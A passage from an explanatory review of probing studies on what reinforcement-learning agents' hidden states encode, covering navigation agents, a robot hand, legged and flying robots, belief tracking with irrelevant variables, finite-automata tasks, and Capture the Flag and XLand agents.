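The researchers also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final hidden state, marking where an agent could and couldn't walk. Each plan covered only the area within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. They scored each plan by its overlap with the true one, which is the area the two share divided by the area that either covers. The average overlap was 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for an untrained network moved along the same paths.

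The decoder was a large network that had learned what houses look like. For instance, when an agent had walked beside one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it, as in a corridor. Wijmans and colleagues accept that the agent's memory could not have produced these plans by itself. The comparison with the untrained network allows for this, because that network's decoder had the same chance to learn about houses. But like any probe score, the figure of 32.5% partly reflects the choice of decoder. In *Grid or Nodes?*, McMillen and Yilmaz (2026) probed the memory of a model trained to predict video. A small linear probe located 66% of the blocks outside the camera's view, and a larger one located 89%.

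### What drops out of the map

The blind agent's memory is an incomplete record of its walk. Wijmans and colleagues trained decoders to predict from the hidden state where the agent had been up to 256 steps earlier. For positions 100 steps back, the decoders were off by about 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres for decoders given the hidden state from a different episode. But they made systematic errors on detours where the agent went out and came back in a rough loop.

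Wijmans and colleagues marked the agent's detours by hand in 216 episodes and found at least one in 62% of them. The average detour took 101 steps and covered about 8 metres, a large part of the agent's experience. Yet a decoder that drew all the places the agent had visited had lower confidence for those on a detour than for the rest of the route. The researchers conclude that the agent forgets its detours and keeps the features of the house that help it reach the goal.

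The second agents' routes fit this conclusion, since the agents given the trained agent's memory cut out more of the first agent's detours. A route that skips the detours stays close to the first agent's path, but the detours on that path lie far from the new route. The researchers measured the average distance from each path to the other and took the difference. It was 0.52 metres with the trained agent's memory, 0.21 with a blank memory and 0.23 with the untrained network's memory.

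That is weaker evidence of forgetting than the decoders' errors, because an agent that remembered a dead end perfectly would also avoid it. The decoders' errors have another possible explanation. The hidden state includes the agent's present position, and the start is always at zero, so a decoder can guess an ordinary stretch of the route by assuming that the agent walked fairly steadily between the two. That guess fails for a loop, so some of the gap in error between loops and ordinary stretches could appear even if the memory stored every part of the walk equally well.

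If the forgetting is real, it is what we would expect from the first section's argument about scarce capacity. An episode can last 2,000 steps, and the agent has to compress all of them into the same 3,072 numbers. After leaving a dead end, it needs to know not to go back in, but it has little use for the shape of the room. The layout did matter while the agent was there, though, so finding out whether reward training also discards facts that never matter requires the controlled tests in the next section.

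#### Agents that can see

Wijmans and colleagues expected that agents with a depth camera might have maps too, but the evidence was inconclusive. Floor plans decoded from a trained sighted agent overlapped the true ones by 40.1%, compared with 42.9% for an untrained network. On another measure, the average of the accuracies for open and blocked areas, the trained agent scored 61.8% and the untrained network 53.1%.

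A sighted agent can look at a wall when it gets there, so it has less need to remember where the wall is. Wijmans and colleagues suspect that agents learn to build maps only when the task has no easier solution. They also suggest that a sighted agent might store sparser information, such as which rooms connect, and use its camera for the details. On either account, better sensors reduced what the agent had to remember, and any detailed floor plan in its memory became harder to distinguish from what an untrained network retains.

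#### One house or many

The researchers also trained agents in just one house each, using three different houses. These agents learned the shortest routes almost perfectly (99% path efficiency) and did not follow walls, but they failed every episode in a new house.

An agent that always trains in the same house can store the layout in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. It can then follow fixed routes without learning to explore. An agent that trains in hundreds of houses has to gather information about the house it is in during each episode.

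The experiment changed the coordinate system as well as the number of houses. The single-house agents received positions in coordinates fixed to the house, whereas the others received positions relative to a new starting point each time. A blind agent without fixed coordinates doesn't know where in the house it is, even if it has been there before. So the result supports the idea that variety produced the general strategy, but the variety included where each walk began and which way the agent faced. Training an agent in a single house with relative coordinates would show how much each change contributed.

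### The hand and the cube

A robot that handles objects needs to know about their physical properties as well as where they are. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, and the learned policy, a recurrent network trained in simulation, only had to move the fingers. A simpler version of the task was to turn a solid block to a given orientation.

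A simulation never matches a real hand exactly, so Akkaya and colleagues varied the simulated physics from one episode to the next and widened the ranges automatically as training went on. By the end, simulated Rubik's cubes were between 49 and 66 millimetres wide and weighed between 36 and 158 grams, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its real strength. The policy did not receive each episode's values.

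This variation made the values worth inferring. If every cube had been 57 millimetres wide, the policy could have stored a single grip in its weights. When the width varies, the best grip changes from episode to episode, and a policy that works out the width from its first few contacts can do better than one that uses a compromise grip. This makes the cube's width an indirectly relevant variable, like the layout of a house.

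#### What the hidden state revealed

Akkaya and colleagues trained small nonlinear probes to predict from the hidden state whether the cube's size, its mass, the strength of gravity and the length of the simulator's time step were each above or below average in the current episode. They tested the probes in new simulated environments, after 1, 30, 60 and 120 steps of 0.08 seconds.

At the first step, the probes' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Within seconds, it rose above 80% for the cube's size (a recovery of more than 0.6) but reached only 50 to 60% for mass (a recovery of 0.2 at best). The policy for the solid block carried more information about mass than the policy for the Rubik's cube. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that this is because the block policy tossed the block to turn it over, which makes weight matter more, while the Rubik's cube policy moved its cube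 slowly to keep the faces aligned. In their view, the probes are more accurate for quantities that matter more to the task.

Importance may not be the whole reason, because some quantities are also easier to observe. The policy receives the positions of the fingertips and the cube, so when the fingers close on the cube, the distance between the fingertips indicates its size. The policy can infer the cube's mass only from how it responds to a push. The supervised capacity check from the second section could help distinguish these explanations. If a new network trained directly to predict mass also scored only 60%, the policy's weak result would be poor evidence about the effect of reward.

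The same problem affects a more detailed measurement. Akkaya and colleagues divided the range of sizes into eight equal bins, so a guess made with no information would have 3 bits of uncertainty. The uncertainty in the probe's predictions fell by about 0.9 bits in under five seconds, then levelled off at about 2. They take this as a sign that policies store only as much information as they need to act optimally. But the uncertainty could also have levelled off because further contact revealed little more about the size, or because the probe couldn't extract everything in the hidden state. They trained this probe only on hidden states from 4.8 seconds into an episode, which could make it less reliable at other times.

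Probes predicted the solid block's size more accurately from policies trained on more varied simulations. The researchers compared four policies, each trained on a wider range of conditions than the one before. After 4.8 seconds, probe accuracy was 68%, 75%, 79% and 83%, respectively. This makes it unlikely that the probes were only picking up information that any recurrent network would retain. However, the first three policies had trained for 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days, so variety and training time increased together, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

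#### Does the hand use what it has inferred?

Behavioural tests suggest that the policy uses at least some of this information. In simulation, Akkaya and colleagues had it flip the whole cube 50 times per trial. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips, which settled at about 4 seconds each. When the researchers erased the hidden state partway through a trial, the next flip was slower, and then the policy sped up again.

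They also kept the hidden state and changed the physics. Flips again slowed and then recovered, but the policy was more likely to fail than after losing its memory. Outdated information seems to have been worse than none, which would make sense if the policy had been adjusting its movements to the old conditions. In a third test, they disabled one of the hand's joints. Failures jumped and then became rarer, but the policy never did quite as well as when the joint had been broken from the start.

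Erasing a memory removes everything in it, and changing the physics altered many quantities at once, so these tests can't show that the policy uses its estimate of size in particular. To test that, a researcher would have to edit the hidden state along the direction for size, as Bush and colleagues did for plans in Sokoban, and see whether the fingers open wider.

The variety in simulation improved performance on the real hand. A policy trained with manually chosen ranges averaged 1.8 flips and turns before failing. One with automatically widened ranges and a comparable amount of training averaged 3.8, and the most extensively trained policy averaged 26.8.

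### Walking and flying robots

More recent work has decoded terrain and other physical properties from robot controllers, but most of these controllers are poor tests of what agents learn from reward, because their developers trained them on these properties directly. In *MILD* (2026), a two-legged robot's controller is trained on reward, but part of it is also trained to estimate the properties of soft ground, using the correct values. In *GM-Loco* (2026), a humanoid robot's controller learned to walk on loose ground by copying a teacher, which had a component trained to reconstruct the properties of the ground.

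The most detailed probing is in *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Its simulated humanoid climbs stairs and slopes without a camera, so like the blind navigator it learns about obstacles by running into them. The humanoid's controller learned from reward, but also from an auxiliary loss for predicting the humanoid's motion and the height of the surrounding ground at the next step. Pan and colleagues added this loss because they thought reward alone might not teach the controller enough about its surroundings.

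In one recorded climb, the decoded estimate of the terrain formed over several steps. When a foot first hit a stair, the estimated slope rose to 0.175 radians, while the true slope was about 0.3. As the other foot made contact, the estimate overshot to more than 0.5, then approached the true value about a second after the first collision. The hidden state seems to combine evidence from successive contacts, much as the robot hand's policy gained information about its cube.

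Pan and colleagues also probed the last layer before the action, which the auxiliary loss doesn't train directly. Linear probes there predicted the forward slope with an R² of 0.66 and the heights of the surrounding ground with an R² of 0.54, so reward training had not removed the terrain information by that layer. But the auxiliary loss had helped put that information in the network, so these scores can't show how much a controller trained on reward alone would have learned. Probing the same controller trained without the auxiliary loss would show this directly.

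Another problem is deciding what a probe should look for. In *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026) point out that a heavy quadrotor, a small aircraft with four propellers, can move exactly like a lighter one with weaker motors. A controller that has to fly both needs information about how the craft responds, but distinguishing between the two doesn't help it fly them. They suggest that such controllers represent a whole family of possible craft, so they trained a decoder to produce a range of likely values for 19 physical parameters instead of a single best guess. Their controller was also trained to reconstruct the parameters, so reward alone can't account for the information it encodes about them.

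Their argument, a physical version of value equivalence, still applies to agents trained only on reward. A probe for mass could fail on a controller that precisely encodes the ratio of thrust to weight, and an experimenter might wrongly conclude that the controller had no information about weight. The same could be true of the robot hand if the cube's weight matters only relative to the strength of the fingers.

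Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025), in *RAPTOR*, likewise expect a flight controller to infer only such ratios. Their controller has just 2,084 parameters and adapts within milliseconds to quadrotors it has never flown, but it learned by imitation. They first trained 1,000 teachers on reward, each for a single quadrotor, and then trained one recurrent student to copy them all. To choose the action that the right teacher would have chosen, the student had to identify which quadrotor it was flying, which no teacher needed to do. It therefore learned to identify quadrotors by copying varied teachers and not directly from reward.

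## Does reward teach the whole hidden state, or only the part that pays?

The blind navigators seemed to forget detours that had mattered while they lasted. A stricter test is to give the environment a feature that never matters to the task, then measure how much information about it the agent carries as training goes on. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, ran this test on agents that had to remember what they had seen.

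### Beliefs in the hidden state

The latent state is the part of an environment's true condition that an agent doesn't observe directly. What the agent has seen and done makes some latent states more likely than others, and researchers call the resulting probabilities the agent's belief. After the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

new b(s′) is proportional to P(o | s′) × [sum over s of P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)]

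Here s is a possible state before the action and s′ a possible state after it. The sum gives the probability of each s′ after the action, and P(o | s′) then gives more weight to the states likely to produce the observation.

The belief contains everything in the agent's history that helps to predict reward or choose an action, so an agent could keep the belief and forget the rest. A recurrent network is well suited to this because it updates its hidden state the way the belief is updated, from the previous state, the last action and the new observation. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate Q-values from reward and tested whether the belief appeared in their hidden states. The networks never received the belief or the probabilities needed to calculate it.

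The researchers knew the rules of each environment, so they could calculate the belief. They estimated the mutual information between the belief and the hidden state, in bits, at many points in training. Their estimator is another network that learns to detect any statistical link between the two and gives a lower limit on the true value.

The simplest environment was the T-Maze, a corridor that ends in a junction with a treasure either up or down. The agent's first observation shows which. After that, every square looks the same until the junction. The agent earns 4 points for the treasure and loses 0.1 for walking into a wall or taking the wrong turn. In a corridor 50 steps long, the agent can be in 51 places and the treasure in two, which makes 102 possible states. A perfect record of the state would therefore hold log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits.

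To choose actions, the agent needs to remember only one of those bits, up or down, because it can see when it reaches the junction. The other 5.67 bits give its position in the corridor. The networks were learning Q-values, which depend on that position because training discounts rewards by 2% for each step of delay. The treasure is worth 4 points at the junction but only about 1.5 at the start. The agents therefore encoded more than their policy required but no more than their value estimates required, like the agent in the first section that had to encode a door's weight. Lambrechts and colleagues likewise note that Q-values generally require more information from the history than the best policy does.

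No network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward, in this corridor or in one twice as long. The task itself requires remembering only one bit in principle, so this minimum probably comes from the training method, which gets an agent to act well by making its Q-values accurate.

Lambrechts and colleagues compared five types of recurrent network and found that networks with more information about the belief tended to earn more reward. The correlation between information and reward was 0.82 in the 50-step corridor and between 0.53 and 0.60 in four other environments. Some of this correlation arises because both information and reward rise during training, but the types of network that were worse at earning reward also gained information more slowly.

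Two of the other environments were versions of Mountain Hike, in which an agent climbs towards a summit and senses only a noisy reading of its altitude. Its reward at each step is its altitude relative to the summit, a negative number, so it should get to the top quickly and keep to the ridges. Because its position is continuous, an exact belief is impractical to compute, so the researchers approximated it with a particle filter, a set of guessed positions. At each step, they moved every guess according to the agent's action, then favoured the guesses that fitted the new altitude reading. In the harder version, where the agent also didn't know which way it was facing, reward rose sharply as the information in the hidden state went from 2.5 to 4.5 bits.

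When Lambrechts and colleagues made the agents take random actions, the information about the belief still increased over training, so the agents' own choice of actions doesn't explain these results. The more random the actions were, the less information there was.

### Adding variables that never matter

The researchers then added irrelevant variables to both environments. Each one is a number x that takes a random walk, and the agent receives a noisy reading of it along with its usual observations:

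x at the start = noise

next x = x + noise

reading = x + noise

The noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The walk does not affect the agent's position, the treasure or the reward, and the agent cannot affect the walk. It is therefore irrelevant, now and later, in the strict sense of the first section. Tracking it closely also requires memory. An ideal observer that combines old and new readings can eventually estimate x with an error variance of about 0.62, compared with 1 for an observer that uses only the latest reading.

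During training, the hidden state gained information about the relevant variables and lost information about the random walks. This happened in the T-Maze and Mountain Hike, with every type of network. Lambrechts and colleagues plot the decline without giving figures, but the curves don't reach zero. With four random walks in the T-Maze, the hidden state still held more information about the walks than about the maze at the end of training, because four random walks contain far more information than the maze does.

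Part of the early decline may come from shorter episodes rather than forgetting. A random walk spreads out over time, so there is more to know about it in a long episode than in a short one. An untrained agent could wander in the 50-step maze for 150 steps before the episode was cut off, whereas a good agent finished in 51. The good agent's hidden state would then contain less information about the walks even if it followed them just as closely. Measuring every copy of the network on the same recorded episodes would remove this problem.

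But shorter episodes can't explain why information about the random walks kept falling, and information about the maze kept rising, long after the agents had reached the best possible policy. By then they had no more reward to gain, but their Q-values could still become more accurate. The decline probably continued because the random walks were disturbing these estimates. Any trace of a walk that affects a Q-value makes it less accurate, and training corrects such errors even when they don't change what the agent does. Irrelevant variables also slowed learning in Mountain Hike, where agents with more of them took longer to find the best policy.

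This is the clearest evidence for the prediction, made by a commenter in the Othello thread, that agents lose whatever information their reward doesn't require. The evidence applies to noisy variables that an agent has to filter out of its inputs. A background fact that adds little noise, like the picture on the wall, interferes less with the estimates, and the agent may retain it longer.

### Dirt and wear in a jet engine

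*Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) compares training on reward with training on observations. It uses TurboSens, a simulated turbofan engine whose latent state has two parts: wear, which builds up slowly, and fouling, a layer of dust and deposits that hides the signs of wear until the agent's maintenance removes it. The agent receives noisy sensor readings that depend on both. The simulator stores the true values, so the researchers could probe for each.

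With PPO, the standard reward-training method from the second section, the encoder tracked the fouling, which the policy had to react to, but discarded information about the wear. The researchers trained another encoder without reward, using JEPA, a method that learns to predict its own encodings of parts of the data. This encoder recovered the wear better but didn't track the fouling. The study's abstract gives only the direction of these differences, so it isn't clear how much information about the wear the PPO encoder lost or how much more the JEPA encoder captured.

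It is also unclear whether the wear was strictly irrelevant. If maintenance removes only dirt, the best time for it may not depend on how worn the engine is. But if wear lowers the reward, an agent needs information about it to predict that reward, as the T-Maze agents needed their distance from the junction. In that case, PPO discarded information that its value function could have used.

The JEPA result suggests that an agent can learn to predict what it observes without learning the whole hidden state. Wear changes slowly, so knowing it helps predict readings far into the future. Fouling disappears whenever the agent cleans the engine, so it may be less useful for prediction. A system that predicts its own encodings can also leave out of them whatever is hard to predict.

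The best results came from training the encoder with JEPA, freezing it, and then training a policy on top of it with PPO. This agent earned as much reward as one trained entirely with PPO, and its encoder kept more information about wear, so the PPO-only agent didn't have to lose that information to earn its reward. The result is slightly puzzling, because a policy that has to react to fouling shouldn't do well with an encoder that leaves it out. Perhaps the frozen encoder kept enough traces of fouling for the policy to use, or perhaps earning a good reward takes less precise information about fouling than the PPO-only agent had learned.

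### A state that the agent could work out

The T-Maze agents and the PPO agent in the engine study learned the parts of the state that their policies had to react to. In a single-author preprint from July 2026, Allchin found many tasks in which reward-trained agents didn't learn even that much.

The tasks use finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1 and the states are "even" and "odd". Each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so the state records whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. At each step, the agent has a 50% chance of getting to choose the symbol, and otherwise the symbol is random. The agent sees every symbol, how many steps remain and whether it gets to choose the current symbol, but it never sees the state. It earns 1 point if the episode ends in "even"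 and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the symbols so far are 1, 0, 1, 1 and one step remains. The state is "odd". If the agent gets to choose the last symbol, it can pick 1 and win. If the symbol is random, the agent has a 50% chance whatever it did before. The best possible success rate is therefore

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

An agent that always chooses at random wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the best possible. For other automata, Allchin computes the best rate by working backwards from the end. If V(q, r) is the chance of success from state q with r steps left, and c is the chance that the agent controls a step, then

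V(q, 0) = 1 if q is a winning state, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = c × [best V(next state, r − 1)] + (1 − c) × [average V(next state, r − 1)]

where the best and the average are over the possible symbols. Dividing an agent's success rate by this optimum gives a score that is 1 for perfect play. All the rewards below are on this scale.

The symbols fully determine the state here, so an agent that has seen all of them only has to learn to compute the state and remember it. A GRU, a common type of recurrent network, passed the supervised capacity check with perfect accuracy, even in episodes four times as long as those it trained on.

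#### How much depends on the training method

Allchin first trained agents with A2C, a simpler method than PPO, and they seemed to learn nothing about the state. This was plausibly because A2C was too weak, or because a single reward at the end of an episode gives too little information for any method to learn from. Before running PPO, Allchin wrote down both explanations and what evidence would favour each. The comparison also varied how training assigns credit for a win, giving either full credit to every action or less to earlier ones.

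The second task in this comparison treats the symbols as the digits of a binary number, and the agent wins if the final number is divisible by 3. The state is the remainder so far. Each new digit changes it to

new remainder = (2 × old remainder + digit) mod 3

The table gives averages over five training runs. The probe gap is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common state. It can reach about 0.46 for parity and 0.60 for divisibility by 3.

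| Method and credit | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gap | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | – | 0.48 | – |
| A2C, full credit | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, less for earlier actions | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full credit | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, less for earlier actions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

Switching to PPO generally made a bigger difference than changing how training assigned credit, which supports the first explanation. But even PPO agents recovered less than half of what was possible on parity, and the results varied widely between runs.

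With five times as much A2C training, reward on divisibility by 3 rose from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe gap rose from 0.02 to 0.34. On parity, the extra training didn't help: reward stayed at 0.67, the same as random play, and the probe gap stayed at 0.02. A researcher who had tested only the shorter A2C runs could have concluded that agents don't learn about remainders from reward, when the agents hadn't trained for long enough.

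#### Larger remainders

Allchin then trained PPO agents on the same task with other divisors and larger batches. For reference, Allchin also trained agents with an auxiliary loss for predicting the true state. The last column gives the reward-only agents' probe gap as a share of the reference agents' gap.

| Divisor | Reward | Probe gap | Share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.83 |
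| 3 | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| 11 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

The share falls unevenly, from almost all of the reference for divisor 3 to less than a third for divisor 11. Each divisor had only five runs, and for most of the larger divisors the runs differed so much that the ups and downs in the middle of the table mean little.

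The agents in this experiment would have received more reward if they had learned the hidden state. With 11 as the divisor, adding the auxiliary loss raised reward by 0.43, nearly doubling it. The T-Maze agents, by contrast, lost track of random walks without losing any reward. Value equivalence can't explain why the agents here failed to learn the state, because it concerns only facts that an agent can do without.

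### Automata that never forget

The number of states doesn't explain which tasks are hard. Parity and divisibility by 2 both have two states, but only parity is hard. Divisibility by 2 is easy because a binary number is even whenever its last digit is 0, so an agent can ignore all the earlier digits.

The two tasks differ in how symbols change the state. When testing divisibility by 2, a 0 leads to the same state from anywhere, so histories that had reached different states can end up in the same one. In parity, a 1 swaps the two states and a 0 leaves them unchanged, so states that differ before a symbol still differ after it. Automata in which every symbol only rearranges the states are called permutation automata. Testing divisibility by any odd number is another example. In these automata, later symbols never make the earlier history irrelevant, so the agent has to keep a running count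 from the first symbol to the last.

Remembering something for a long time is easier than keeping a count. PPO agents solved a task that required them to store one fact and use it much later, as the T-Maze does.

To test whether this property predicts failure, Allchin randomly generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton counted as a failure of state learning if the probe's average recovery was below 0.5.

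| Type of automaton | State not recovered | State recovered, reward below 0.85 | State recovered, reward at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation (103) | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other (50) | 20 | 13 | 17 |

The property is a good warning sign of failure, but agents also failed to learn the state of 20 of the 50 automata without it. Moving the threshold for recovery to 0.3 or 0.7 changed the number of failures but not the pattern. When Allchin probed the agents on random play instead of their own, they still failed on 93 of the 103 permutation automata.

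An automaton can have two states that call for the same actions and offer the same chance of winning. An agent has no reason to tell such states apart, so it would be unfair to test whether it does. Allchin therefore merged all states that were equivalent in this way however many steps remained, and tested the agents again. No automaton changed category. Some of the remaining distinctions may still be unnecessary at particular moments. In parity, for instance, the state does not affect the best action until the last step, although the agent has to keep track of it to know it then.

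These proportions are weak evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere, because Allchin deliberately included many permutation automata. These are expected to be the hardest kind, and they make up only about 1% of suitable random automata. The agents learned all seven automata extracted from real records of processes such as hospital billing and loan applications, none of which was a permutation automaton. The automaton that checks the last digit of a product barcode is a permutation automaton, but the agents' probe gap on it was only 0.03.

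#### Why the reward might not reach early actions

Allchin proposes that the difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. Suppose an agent playing parity picks 1 early in an episode, and its later choices don't depend on what has happened. If even one later symbol is random, it switches the state half the time. The episode then ends in "even" with probability 0.5 whether the agent picked 0 or 1, so the final reward carries no information about the early choice.

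In other permutation automata, random symbols blur the effect of an action more gradually. Allchin proves that the average training signal for an action with s steps still to come is at most

B × √n × (c + (1 − c)σ)^s

where n is the number of states, c is again the chance that the agent controls a step, and B limits how strongly a single action can adjust the network. The number σ is the factor by which one random symbol shrinks the differences between states. For parity, σ is 0, so with half the steps under the agent's control the last term is 0.5^s. Ten steps from the end, that is about one thousandth. By contrast, if an early mistake leads to a state from which the agent can't escape, the mistake still affects the reward at the end and training can correct it.

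The proof holds only for an agent that doesn't yet respond to the symbols it sees, which is roughly how an agent starts out. Once an agent has learned to respond, it can undo the effect of a random symbol, and its early actions can affect the reward again. The last few actions also receive a stronger signal, and since a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, learning from those actions could improve its memory throughout. The argument therefore describes an obstacle at the start of training and doesn't rule out learning. PPO agents did learn the remainders for 3, a permutation automaton, almost as well as the reference agents. The argument also doesn't explain most of the 20 failures among the other automata, where early actions usually still affected the reward.

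### Missing knowledge and poor use of knowledge

In one of Allchin's tasks, the agent wins if the last four symbols are 1000, and the state is how much of this pattern has just appeared. The agents earned a reward of only 0.41, but the probe gap was 0.62, so they encoded the state well. With the barcode automaton, reward was also far below the optimum, but the probe found almost no trace of the state. Across the nine tasks where agents fell at least a quarter short of the best possible reward, probe gaps ranged from 0.03 to 0.65, so the shortfall gave almost no indication of which agents encoded the state.

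An agent can play poorly and still use what it represents. Allchin edited the activations of agents on a similar task, where the winning pattern is 101, and checked whether they switched to the action that was right for the edited state. They switched in 4% to 47% of cases, depending on the training run, compared with 4% to 7% after random edits of the same size. In two of the five runs, the edit worked no better than a random one. In the other three, the agents were using the state at least some of the time, and their poor results must have had another cause as well.

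The opposite combination, high reward without the state, would be the best evidence that agents can succeed by using shortcuts, but it was rare. Of the 106 automata whose state the probes failed to recover, agents earned at least 0.85 on only two, and the median reward was 0.48. Probes recovered the state in 26 of the 28 automata on which agents earned at least 0.85. In these small tasks, an agent that did well had nearly always learned the state, so knowledge was missing mainly because agents had failed to learn the task.

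Allchin's preliminary test on Qwen2.5 language models also found no case in which a model achieved high reward without representing the state, but the models already represented part of the state in short episodes before any reward training.

### Filling the gap

Agents can learn more of the state if they get information about it from something besides the final reward. Allchin tested this on divisibility by 5, where PPO agents in an earlier set of three runs had a reward of 0.50 and a probe gap of 0.17. Allchin then gave the agents one extra symbol at each step, which identified the current state one time in ten and was random otherwise. This change alone raised the reward to 0.90 and the probe gap to 0.38, although the agents still trained only on reward.

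Adding an auxiliary loss for predicting the extra symbol raised the reward slightly further, to 0.93, and the probe gap to 0.47, which matched agents trained to predict the true state. The loss raised reward more in episodes much longer than those in training, from 0.61 to 0.80. Unlike a loss for predicting the true state, it needs no labels, so a developer could use it in an environment whose state is unknown.

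Training agents to predict a symbol helped only when the symbol carried information about the state. When the extra symbol was always random, agents trained to predict it did no better than before, with a reward of 0.50 and a probe gap of 0.14. On parity and divisibility by 3, adding a loss for predicting the ordinary symbols taught the agents nothing more and sometimes lowered their reward. Half of those symbols are random, and the rest depend on the state only if the agent already uses the state to choose its actions.

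Lambrechts and colleagues suggest a more direct auxiliary loss that would train a network to increase the mutual information between its hidden state and the belief. They didn't test it, and it would work only where developers can calculate or approximate the belief. It could also undo some of the filtering that their agents had learned, unless developers first decided which variables mattered and excluded the random walks.

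Changing the task can also help. Allchin gave the agents an extra symbol that leaves the remainder unchanged, so that they could stop in a winning state whenever they had control. Reward rose from 0.50 to 0.89, but the probe gap rose only from 0.17 to 0.27. The agents earned most of the available reward while representing little more than half as much of the state as the agents with the auxiliary loss.

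## What does training on many tasks in open-ended worlds add?

Each agent in the previous section had a single task, so it had no use for facts that didn't help with that task. An agent with many tasks may need a fact for only one of them. Suppose the door agent from the first section is rewarded in most episodes for opening the door, but in some for standing under the seascape. It can now earn more reward by learning to recognise the picture on the wall. If this holds more generally, agents trained on many tasks should represent more of their world than agents trained on one, but they still shouldn't represent facts that none of their tasks needs.

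Researchers call an environment open-ended if it keeps presenting new problems as the agent improves. A program can vary the goal and generate a new world for each episode, so memorising a layout doesn't help. If other players are also learning, the problem changes as they improve.

XLand, a simulated 3D environment from DeepMind, does all of this. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define a task in XLand as

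x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ))

Here w is the starting world, with its terrain, movable objects and players. Player i has the goal gᵢ, and π₂ to πₙ are the policies of the players other than the agent. A goal combines simple relations, such as holding an object or being near one, into one or more options. One goal could be "hold a purple sphere near a yellow sphere, or see the opponent". The agent earns 1 point at every step where all the relations in at least one option are true. During training, the task generator adjusts the tasks to the agent's performance.

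### Facts that help a team win

An earlier DeepMind project used only one game, but with new maps and changing teammates and opponents. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents together on Capture the Flag in a modified version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team of two tries to take the flag from the other team's base and carry it home. A capture counts only if the team's own flag is at its base. Tagging an opponent makes them drop any flag they are carrying and sends them back to base. The agents saw only the first-person image on their own screens. After about 450,000 games, they won more often than strong human players.

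An agent rewarded only for the result of each match learned nothing. Jaderberg and colleagues therefore rewarded 13 kinds of event, such as picking up a flag, and used the training process to adjust the size of each reward so that agents won more matches.

To find out what the agents represented, the researchers wrote 40 yes-or-no questions about the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each about five moments, from 20 frames earlier to 20 frames later, for a total of 200 facts. The agents received 15 observations a second, so these moments were at most about a second and a half away. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict each fact from the hidden state, using 4.5 million game situations, with separate episodes for training and testing. They evaluated the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random situation where the answer is yes than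 to a random one where it is no, which is 50% for a probe that guesses.

When asked whether both flags were lying away from their bases, the best agent scored 91%, and a baseline agent that had trained only with and against copies of itself scored 70%. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect is 1, those scores are 0.82 and 0.40. More varied teammates and opponents may not explain the whole gap, because the baseline also had a simpler memory and fixed rewards. Jaderberg and colleagues trained intermediate versions that changed fewer things at once, but they compared those versions on skill and didn't probe them. They did probe copies of the best agent from different stages of training. It learned about its own base first, then about the opponents' base and picking up the flag, and later about tagging and its teammate's situation.

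#### Out of sight

Some of the decoded facts concern players that the agent often can't see. One neuron was active when the agent's teammate was holding the flag, and rarely otherwise. Early in training, this information was spread over many neurons, but by about 200,000 games a single neuron carried it. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity predicted a fact with more than 97% accuracy. This threshold is less strict than it sounds for rare events, because always predicting "no" would also be highly accurate.

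An agent also has a simpler way to know who has the flag, because the game displays the status of the flags on the screen. Jaderberg and colleagues measured which pixels most affected a similar neuron, one for an opponent holding the flag. These pixels were on the opponents at first, but on the status display once the flag had returned to its base. Agents that seem to keep track of unseen players may therefore partly be reading the display. Knowledge of the past, such as whether the agent has seen its teammate recently, is better evidence of memory.

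The agent also had a separate memory store, and the researchers recorded which entries it read. On a new indoor map, it first read entries made along its path. Once it had found the entrances to the two bases, it mostly read entries made there. A player needs to find these entrances again to steal a flag and bring it home.

The questions that Jaderberg and colleagues describe are about flags, bases, players and rooms, all of which matter for winning. They could also have tested for irrelevant knowledge, because the program that generates indoor maps scatters artwork over the walls. A probe for which picture the agent had just passed would have been close to the seascape test, although an agent might use pictures as landmarks.

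They attribute what the agents learned purely to reinforcement learning, but every agent was also trained with two auxiliary losses, one for predicting reward from a few recent frames and one for controlling how the pixels on its screen change. The second could teach an agent about things that have little to do with flags. Without a comparison to agents trained on game reward alone, we can't tell how much these losses contributed.

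### A new goal in every episode

XLand varies the goal as well as the map and the players, so it is a better place to look for effects of training on many tasks. Stooke and colleagues recorded their agent's activations during 30,000 episodes of tasks it had not trained on. They examined three parts of the network: a recurrent memory, a part that encodes the goal, and a part that combines the first two before the network chooses an action.

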